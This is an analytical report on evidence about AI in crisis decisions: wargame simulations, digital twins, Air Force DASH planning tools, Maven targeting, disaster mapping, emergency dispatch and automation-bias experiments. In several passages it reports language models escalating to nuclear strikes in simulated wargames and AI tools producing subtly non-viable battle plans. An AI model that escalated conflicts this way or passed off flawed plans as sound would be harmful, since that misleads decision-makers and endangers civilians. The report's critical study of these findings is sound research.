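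Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players, so their figures can't show that models escalate more than people would in the same game. Human players also use nuclear weapons in wargames. In 1983 the US exercise Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it helped move American policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled. It could have that effect because it shocked the people involved.

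The objection has less force against Payne's other purpose, because if staff ask a language model for options in a crisis, its leanings will affect what they see, and they will need data about those leanings. Panda and Reddie's point largely holds for adversary simulation. They would rather use the models to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, suggest how an opponent might respond and sort through hundreds of pages of notes after the game. In all of these jobs, a person still makes the decisions that the game is meant to study.

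### Simulating the public

Simulating the public means predicting the behaviour of thousands of people instead of a single government's choice. One approach is to build "digital twins" of survey respondents. Researchers give a language model a real person's answers to earlier surveys and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Emergency planners could, in principle, ask ten thousand twins whether they would leave before a hurricane.

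Researchers can test the twins by asking them and the real people the same new questions. The averages may match even if the individual answers don't. If 60 percent of residents would leave and 60 percent of twins say they would, a planner can estimate how many shelter beds to open. But to decide whose doors to knock on, the planner also needs the twins who say they would stay to correspond to the people who really would. Correlation measures this kind of match. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, while one of 0.2 would mean that the twins' answers account for only 4 percent of the variation among people (0.2² = 0.04).

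Twins can also be too much alike, which could be the more serious fault in an evacuation. In the earlier example, 50,000 cars must leave on roads that carry 2,000 an hour. If residents set off evenly over 25 hours, the roads just cope. If their twins have the same average departure time but all leave within four hours, the simulation shows 12,500 cars an hour and a huge traffic jam. Officials might then stagger the evacuation by district and make some families wait, to prevent a jam that would not have happened. A simulation could also underestimate the problem by leaving out the few hundred people who refuse to go and will need rescuing.

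In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, language models behaved much the same whether they were told to play pacifists or sociopaths. Those players were invented, not modelled on real respondents, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model will reproduce the differences between a retired fisherman and a newcomer with two small children.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* reports that researchers have mostly checked whether simulated publics look coherent and plausible, not whether they help anyone make decisions. Its authors, who worked with a university emergency team, knew of no policymakers who had made such simulations part of their practice. They also cite a warning that speculative results can look concrete and give decision-makers misplaced confidence.

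### Plausible is not the same as predicted

The Russia specialists at George Mason could judge whether ChatGPT behaved like the Russia they knew, but not whether it did what Russia would have done, because Russia has not anchored that platform. Wolfe accepts that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently hard to check.

Judging a simulation by whether experts find it realistic can even penalize an accurate one. Leaders most need a warning when an adversary is about to do something experts don't expect. A model that correctly predicted that action would look unrealistic to those experts, and its developers might mistake the prediction for an error and remove it before the next game.

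*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tests AI models on a dispute over Greenland, compares the models' actions with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is a better test than judging whether the actions seem plausible, but the models' training data probably covers those disputes, so a model might reproduce the historical pattern and still fail in a new crisis. Some developers don't claim that their simulations predict anyone's behavior. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to explore theories of conflict, and explicitly does not aim to show that the models mirror real leaders or states.

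New crises happen too rarely to show whether a simulator's predictions are reliable. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts whether an adversary will escalate or back down in seven out of ten crises. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 17 percent of the time. Getting 70 right out of 100 by luck would be very unlikely, but it could take decades to collect 100 comparable crises, and by then the adversary would have different leaders. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, can check more than 100 forecasts in a single season.

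Forecasting tournaments offer a record closer to that of hurricane forecasts. Entrants give probabilities for events that will soon be decided, such as whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by the end of the month, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. AI systems now compete with people in these tournaments, and by September 2026 one had won a seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus. Such a win is a much better reason to listen to a system than a convincing imitation of Putin, because nobody could know the answers in advance.

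It is still evidence about forecasting, and a system can forecast well without being good at playing the people involved. To judge that a ceasefire is unlikely, it may only need to know how rarely such talks succeed. A system whose predictions are good on average can also be wrong at a critical moment, as Payne's games illustrate. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. But in one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes on the final turn after Gemini had predicted it would stop at a conventional mobilisation. Gemini based that prediction on how often GPT-5.2 had done less than it threatened.

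Leaders in a crisis also ask questions that forecasting tournaments can rarely score. Norway's government would want to know what Russia will do if Norway boards the platform and what Russia will do if Norway waits. Norway can only do one of these at that moment, so half of the forecast can never be checked. Simulations are most attractive for this kind of comparison, but there will always be less evidence of their accuracy here than for other forecasts.

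A simulated adversary can be useful to staff even if they don't trust its odds. If one run in twenty has Russia banning oil exports and nobody had considered that, staff can check how much oil is in storage, which is worth knowing whether the true chance is 5 percent or 30. They should not tell the minister that there is a 5 percent chance of an export ban, because that figure measures how often one model, with one prompt, gave a particular answer. For a probability, they would do better to ask a narrow question with a specific date to a human or AI forecaster whose past answers have been scored.

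## How much time do AI tools save before a decision is made?

AI tools can write options for a commander in seconds, while staff need a quarter of an hour. The best-known figures come from three experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, companies and Air Force programmers built software for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the results with what people produced without the software.

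### Three experiments in Las Vegas

In the DASH-1 exercise in April, battle managers from the US and Canada had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. They played through a simulated battle without AI, then a similar one with tools from four companies and an Air Force team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, reports that average decision time with the tools fell to a seventh of what it had been without them. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people had, with about the same level of error.

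The tools may have looked more effective than they were because the battle managers got them only in the second battle, after practising in the first. The second battle may also have been easier. Researchers usually guard against this by giving half the crews the tools first. Even with the same error rate as a crew, a tool that writes more solutions will produce more bad ones. If a crew alone writes ten solutions and eight are valid, a tool with the same error rate and three times as many valid solutions would write 24 good ones and six bad ones, leaving someone with four more mistakes to catch.

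DASH-2, in July, had a narrower task: choosing the best available weapon for a target already identified. Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools ten in "roughly eight seconds", said Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the gain at 400-fold, based on one option every 320 seconds from staff and one every 0.8 seconds from the tools. A commander who just wants a set of options would get it 120 times sooner (8 seconds instead of 960), and the 400-fold figure is higher because it also counts the tools' longer list as extra speed.

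Claude added that some of the tools' options were not viable, and that the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. That mistake is harder to notice than sending a tank on an air mission, because a checker has to know both the weapon and the forecast.

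A few days earlier, Henley had reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if people's plans also had flaws. Henley adds that in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, but only the 70 percent figure was observed.

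In September, DASH-3 required fuller plans. Personnel from the US, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. They typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

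| Experiment | People alone | AI tools | Quality of the tools' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Starting time not given | Average decision time of people using the tools cut to a seventh | Errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH-2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | "On par" overall, but not all options viable |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under 1 minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

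Henley also quotes a claim that the DASH-3 tools were "up to 90% faster". Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves almost two minutes rather than under one, so the two speed figures probably don't measure the same thing.

### What "best in class" leaves out

The 97 percent score came from a single tool. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, but the Air Force's account doesn't include the other tools' scores. It also compares the best tool with typical human performance rather than with the best crew.

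Picking the best of several scores can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose seven tools are equally good, and 80 percent of each tool's plans are viable. If evaluators score 20 plans from each, the top tool will score 90 percent or more by luck about four times in five. Scoring hundreds of plans would largely remove this effect, but the Air Force has not said how many it scored.

Preparation probably explains this result more than luck does. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, said that the company with the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. People got the same 20 or so pages, and often forgot or misremembered details under pressure.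 The figure of less than a minute apparently excludes the company's preparation. Staff could prepare the material in advance for a campaign they have planned for months, but they would not have had time to do so for new documents in a sudden crisis.

Ohlund also cautioned that the organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 percent figure is therefore of little use for judging how experienced planners would do on familiar work. It is a better guide to how people cope with an unfamiliar crisis, as the fire chiefs at the burning pumping station had to.

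The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields manually. The example of a bad plan in DASH-2 involved clouds, so the 97 percent figure may not show whether the best tool would avoid that kind of mistake. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's own research laboratory, collected data on the operators in DASH-2 and was a partner in the other two experiments. But the public figures come from press releases and from officers who run the programme, and these officers describe some of the figures as initial results. The releases omit how many operators took part and how evaluators decided that a plan was viable, and the Air Force does not seem to have published the full data. It announced another DASH in September 2026, this time with a crew led by a member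 of the Space Force. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again reports that such tools can greatly shorten the time from target to strike.

### How a 400-fold gain shrinks

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. The steps surely don't all take equally long, but if they did, doing one of them instantly would save less than 8 percent of the planning time.

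Suppose a crisis staff needs 60 minutes from the first signal to the order, and spends 16 of them writing options. A tool that writes options in eight seconds cuts the total to about 44 minutes, which is useful but makes the whole process only 1.36 times faster. Making the tool a thousand times faster would save less than eight more seconds. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Here p is 16/60 and s is 120.

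Someone also has to check the options. Checking ten options at two minutes each takes 20 minutes, which brings the total to about 64 minutes, four more than without the tool. This comparison slightly understates the tool's benefit, because staff would normally check their own options too. If the original hour included six minutes for checking three options, the new total would be about 58 minutes, so the 400-fold gain would save about two minutes overall.

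How staff check the options affects the time saved more than how fast the tool writes them. The totals below start from the 44 minutes and again allow two minutes per check.

| How staff check the ten options | Time spent checking | Whole decision |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0 minutes | 44 minutes |
| One person checks all ten | 20 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Five people check two each | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
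| One person stops at the first viable option, if 70% are viable | 3 minutes on average | 47 minutes |

Stopping at the first viable option is close to what Klein's fire officers did in their heads. It saves 13 minutes only because the staff don't read most of the tool's output, so they may miss the best option.

Longer lists make the problem worse. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes each, checking 6,000 solutions would take 200 hours. Many were presumably small variations. Software could rank them and show only the top three, but staff would then depend on the ranking, which someone would also have to test, preferably before the crisis.

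### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Checking the output matters at least as much for the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for choosing targets, because that output can lead to a strike within minutes. Maven, built mainly by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other feeds on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the forces that could strike each one by factors such as distance and fuel.

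The most quoted claim about Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). In exercises, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. It studied how the army built and bought the system, and does not explain how anyone established that the two cells performed equally well. Exercises are also easier than a war, and sensors and networks had improved since the Iraq war for reasons unrelated to Maven. The comparison might still be roughly right, but nobody outside the programme can check it.

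The claim is also about staff rather than time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the statement that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. That factor seems to come from dividing 2,000 staff by 20, but a cell with a hundredth of the staff could take just as long over each target.

Army leaders hope units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people split these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

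In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The article also repeats an anonymous official's claim that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognises objects in images. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

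Strikes per day are a poor measure of decision time because they also depend on how many aircraft and munitions are available. Planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, although the forces still had Maven, so something other than the software must have determined the pace. A count of strikes also includes mistaken ones, and according to media reports, the first day's targets included a school.

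Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that information reached senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. The claimed saving is in the wait for information, not in the decision itself.

Large savings at that stage are plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts had once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If he was right, software that collected the data instantly could make their work up to 33 times faster (1 divided by 0.03). His percentages are probably rhetorical, but if collecting data was by far the longest step, as he said, Maven could save more time than a tool that only writes options, because it speeds up that step.

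### Mapping hurricane damage in minutes

Emergency teams have a similar problem after a hurricane, when they have more aerial images than their staff can examine. In 2024 a Florida state team flew drones over areas hit by Hurricanes Debby and Helene, and a Texas A&M model labelled the damage to each building in the images. It assessed 415 buildings in 18 minutes of computing, or 2.6 seconds each, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025). A model that labels roads processed an area of about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025).

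Computing is only part of the wait for a map. A crew also has to fly the drone, software has to stitch the photographs together, and someone has to transfer the files to the computer. The images of the 415 buildings came to about 21 gigabytes. Sending them over a weak mobile connection of 10 megabits a second would take 4.7 hours, about 16 times as long as the computing. Putting the computer next to the drone crew avoids the slow transfer, and the road model's developers say the hardware they used could reasonably go into the field.

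Getting suitable pictures can be harder than processing them quickly. *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) explains that agencies in Florida directed the flights for their own purposes, without the model in mind. The images' resolution ranged from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres per pixel, and the developers found that this variation made the model less accurate. Responders tolerated more errors in the road maps when they got them earlier, which makes sense when the alternative is no map. They would have preferred more detailed categories of damage.

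*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that the software used in a 2026 exercise called CURSE'26 took an average of 209 seconds to analyse a map. People who examined the images by hand found damage to only 31 of the 320 buildings, so a model that labelled every building undamaged would have been right 90 percent of the time. Because accuracy is easy to misread when most buildings are intact, a rescue coordinator should ask what share of the damaged buildings the model finds, and how many of its damage labels are correct, before relying on a fast map.

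### An earlier alert without an earlier decision

A tool can also work faster than people without speeding up their work. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of one such tool in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. A model analysed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it.

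| Who recognised the cardiac arrest? | Calls included | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All calls the model processed | 85.0% |
| Dispatchers | All calls the model processed | 77.5% |
| Dispatchers shown an alert | Calls the model flagged | 93.1% |
| Dispatchers not shown an alert | Calls the model flagged | 90.5% |

The dispatchers' scores are higher in the last two rows because the trial excluded every cardiac arrest the model missed, and those were presumably harder for people to recognise too. The difference between 93.1 and 90.5 percent was not statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest whether or not they saw an alert, although the alerts appeared about 20 seconds earlier on average.

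The trial can't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of cardiac arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

The alerts were also wrong more than four times in five. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent about 1,500 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The model failed to process a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small and kept going down.

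Researchers in Sweden have also found that a model recognised cardiac arrests in a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) includes this result in a review of 18 studies. Like many speed claims, the result compares the model's time with the dispatchers' time and does not show that anyone sent help 22 seconds sooner.

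### Timing the whole decision

Lee and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency dispatch, the Copenhagen trial and one from Sweden. The Swedish trial's results are more encouraging, and it comes closest to timing a whole decision.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied situations in which one ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. In a random half of these situations, a model marked the patient it rated most at risk, and the dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst.

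Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3 percent of situations with the model and 62.5 percent without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time, so the model almost doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance, from 6.8 percentage points to 12.6. But the result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers warn that using a different random seed to fill in missing data could make it non-significant. Dispatchers also knew when they were getting help, and some may have tried again when no recommendation appeared. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's overall risk of bias as high.

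| Median time | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| From comparing the patients to sending the ambulance | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Full dispatch time for the patient chosen first | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Full dispatch time for all patients | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Choosing between patients took less than half as long, and the chosen patient's dispatch time fell by about a tenth. The median dispatch time for all patients did not change, since better choices don't add ambulances. The researchers did not plan the analysis of these times before the trial, so the times are weaker evidence than the figures on correct choices. Still, the pattern is much like that in the invented 60-minute cycle, where a large time saving in one step produced a modest saving overall.

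Emergency services in Anyang, China, saved more time after introducing an AI system that covers more of the rescue. *Implementation of an ai-enabled multimodal emergency care system* compares 587 cases before the change with 621 afterwards. Median response time fell from 9.8 to 6.7 minutes, and the share of cardiac arrest patients whose circulation returned rose from 18 to 31 percent. But the study did not assign cases at random, so new staff, better roads or extra training in the same period could account for part of the difference.

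AI tools have clearly shortened some steps, including writing options, labelling damage and choosing between patients. Gathering data for targeting has probably become faster, although the public evidence comes mostly from people involved in the programme. None of these studies timed a government's or commander's entire decision in a real crisis. The DASH-1 figure covers one task in a simulation, and the Swedish times are for routine calls.

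An exercise team could time a whole decision with existing technology. It could give half the groups the AI tool and log when, in every group, the first signal arrived, the leader received the report, checking ended and the order went out. Months after the event, investigators in Valencia determined to the second when the phone alert was sent, though no one had planned an experiment.

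## Do people under pressure follow good AI advice and reject bad advice?

A tool that saves a commander 15 minutes can still leave him worse off if he follows its bad advice or rejects its good advice. Experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public have produced conflicting results about which of these mistakes people tend to make.

### What advice is worth

Suppose a duty officer judges whether a bridge will survive the night, and then reads an AI system's judgement. If the two agree, she keeps her answer. If they disagree, one of them must be right, because there are only two possible answers. Let r be the rate at which she switches when only the AI is right, and w the rate at which she switches when only she is right. Her final accuracy is:

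P(both right) + r × P(only the AI right) + (1 − w) × P(only the officer right)

Suppose an officer is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of cases, only the AI in 24 percent, only the officer in 14 percent and neither in 6 percent. If she is cautious, she might follow the AI in half the cases where only it is right (r = 0.5) and in a fifth of the cases where only she is right (w = 0.2). Her final accuracy is then 56 + 12 + 11.2 = 79.2 percent. If she is trusting, with r = 0.9 and w = 0.8, it is 56 + 21.6 + 2.8 = 80.4 percent.

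The AI's accuracy may be very different in a crisis unlike those in its training data. The table repeats the calculation for an AI that is right 40 percent of the time and for one that is right 95 percent of the time.

| Final accuracy | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 80% | AI right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cautious officer with AI | 83.6% | 79.2% | 67.6% |
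| Trusting officer with AI | 92.9% | 80.4% | 47.2% |
| Officer who always sides with whichever is right | 98.5% | 94% | 82% |

If the AI is right 80 percent of the time in familiar crises, trusting it scores 1.2 points higher than caution in those crises, but 20.4 points lower in an unfamiliar crisis if its accuracy drops to 40 percent. An officer who can't tell which kind of crisis she is in should therefore trust the AI only if the chance of an unfamiliar one is below about 6 percent. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time in familiar crises, trusting it scores 9.3 points higher than caution there, and the threshold rises to about 31 percent.

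Advice improves on the officer's own judgement only if r × P(only the AI right) is greater than w × P(only the officer right). With the 80 percent system, 24r must exceed 14w, so she gains even if she follows right and wrong advice equally often. With the 40 percent system, 12r must exceed 42w, so she has to follow right advice more than 3.5 times as often as wrong advice. The cautious officer follows right advice only 2.5 times as often, so she would have done slightly better without the AI.

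In practice, the officer's errors and the AI's are rarely independent. If they rely on the same broken gauge, they will often be wrong together, so they will disagree less often and the AI's advice will be less useful.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

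People's likelihood of changing their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

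But the 25 percent counts every switch, including switches to the right answer. The drop to 16 percent could mean that people with more background were harder to fool, or just more stubborn. An analysis in the appendix supports the first explanation, at least for people who had done badly in practice. Among those with the least background in AI, only about half of the switches on AI advice were from a wrong answer to a right one, so on balance the advice did them no good. The share was nearly 70 percent among those with the most background. The sample can't have included many real experts, since only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

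People who were better at the task were also less willing to switch. Those who got every practice round right switched in response to 18 percent of AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

### What the West Point cadets did

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. They analysed AI advice only in the easier rounds, where a participant could work out the right answer from the image.

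| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. About half the advice was wrong, so the estimated shares for trials with wrong advice are roughly twice as high. Even these are probably lower than w, because they seem to include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

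The figure of about 45 percent probably overstates how often both groups rejected good advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them, which makes about 519 trials. Kahn and colleagues report 516, so they seem to have counted nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept that answer was counted as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

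The better-supported result is that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training may explain this, but they can't prove it. The cadets' greater skill at the task may also explain it. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, so following advice that is right half the time would barely lower their accuracy. It would lower the accuracy of a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time much more. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

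Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on testing is sensible in real life, where it is usually some guide to accuracy, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. A supplier who exaggerated its product's testing could have misled the cadets in the same way.

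### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest study of serving personnel. It ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it found strong evidence of aversion to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

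In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The abstract is slightly more cautious, reporting only that such "explainable AI" features reduced aversion to AI and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

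This comparison shows which source soldiers preferred, but not whether they could tell good intelligence from bad. If they approved fewer of the AI's recommended strikes whether or not the recommendations were correct, they would have rejected more of its good advice along with more of its mistakes. Preferring human officers would also be reasonable if the officers were more reliable. Explanations that close the gap could raise r, w or both. The study is still good evidence against the common claim that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a machine recommends, although Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

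Some of this reluctance may be moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants got advice from a robot or a person. Several in the robot group doubted that the robot understood right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought it was useful for intelligence but not for advice. None mentioned following it blindly, but people rarely describe themselves that way, so their explanations are weak evidence of what they would do in combat.

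Even officers who are averse to AI advice can approve more bad strikes if the AI proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If 5 percent of the targets from each source were mistakes, and officers approved half of the mistaken targets from the human process but only a fifth of those from the AI, they would approve two or three mistaken strikes a year from the human process and about 180 from the AI.

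Commanders can also decide how much operators must rely on an AI system before any operator sees a target. Early press reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders chose to require. If an army requires operators to accept any target above a certain score, it hardly matters how sceptical each operator would have been in an experiment.

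### People who followed a faulty machine

Other experiments found that people followed bad advice about whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgements. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, though people trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

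The advice in the exercise was random, so following it would make anyone who was better than chance less accurate. For example, someone who is right 70 percent of the time would be right only 57 percent of the time if she gave way in two out of three disagreements with a coin toss.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant through a building, and later artificial smoke and an alarm simulated a fire. All 26 participants followed the robot towards the exit it indicated, although half of them had seen it guide people badly minutes before. The participants thought they might be in a real fire, which makes the result more convincing than survey answers. But they may have assumed that whoever installed an emergency robot had given it the right exit, which is a reasonable assumption in an unfamiliar building.

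Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, used a more complicated decision. It gave 113 people one minute and 45 seconds to assess each of five crises between the United States and North Korea. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators did not look very alarming, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

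| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| AI had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI had made one glaring mistake | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people, 4 of 44 and 3 of 34, so the main finding depends on about eight extra people who launched. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Tao did not test a human adviser, and acknowledges that a credible human analyst might have persuaded just as many people.

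In Tao's study, seeing the AI fail once seems to have made participants much more careful, but Robinette's participants followed a robot that had just failed. One possible reason is that Tao's participants saw the failure in the same task and could check the next warning against the indicators. Robinette's participants had watched the robot lose its way before the smoke appeared, but they couldn't learn from that where the exit was.

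### What time pressure adds

These experiments put people under time pressure, but few of them isolate its effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined a time limit with more thoroughly hidden features in their harder rounds and analysed the two together as "difficulty". In those rounds, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on AI advice and about 4 points more often on human advice, so they relied slightly more on advice in general, not on AI in particular.

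In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct assessment because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

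Relying more on AI when rushed can be reasonable rather than a bias. If an officer is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the AI is right in 63 percent of their disagreements. If haste cuts her accuracy to 55 percent and leaves the AI's unchanged, that share rises to 77 percent, and she has more reason to switch to the AI's answer. But an unfamiliar crisis may both rush her and make the AI less accurate. If the AI's accuracy falls to 40 percent while hers is 55, it will be right in only about 35 percent of disagreements, and the habit of deferring to it that helped her in ordinary emergencies will make her decisions worse.

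### Taking the AI's side when it takes yours

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. Participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers and behavioural scientists, who worked in groups through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technologies, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third also included AI warnings about where bias might enter the decision.

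Groups tended to take the system's output as reassurance when it matched their expectations. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," said one participant. When the output contradicted their expectations, they were more likely to set it aside than to look into it. Few groups described points at which a user would stop to question the model's assumptions or consider how to spot its errors. Participants also thought that leaders who were unsure of themselves might rely too heavily on such a system.

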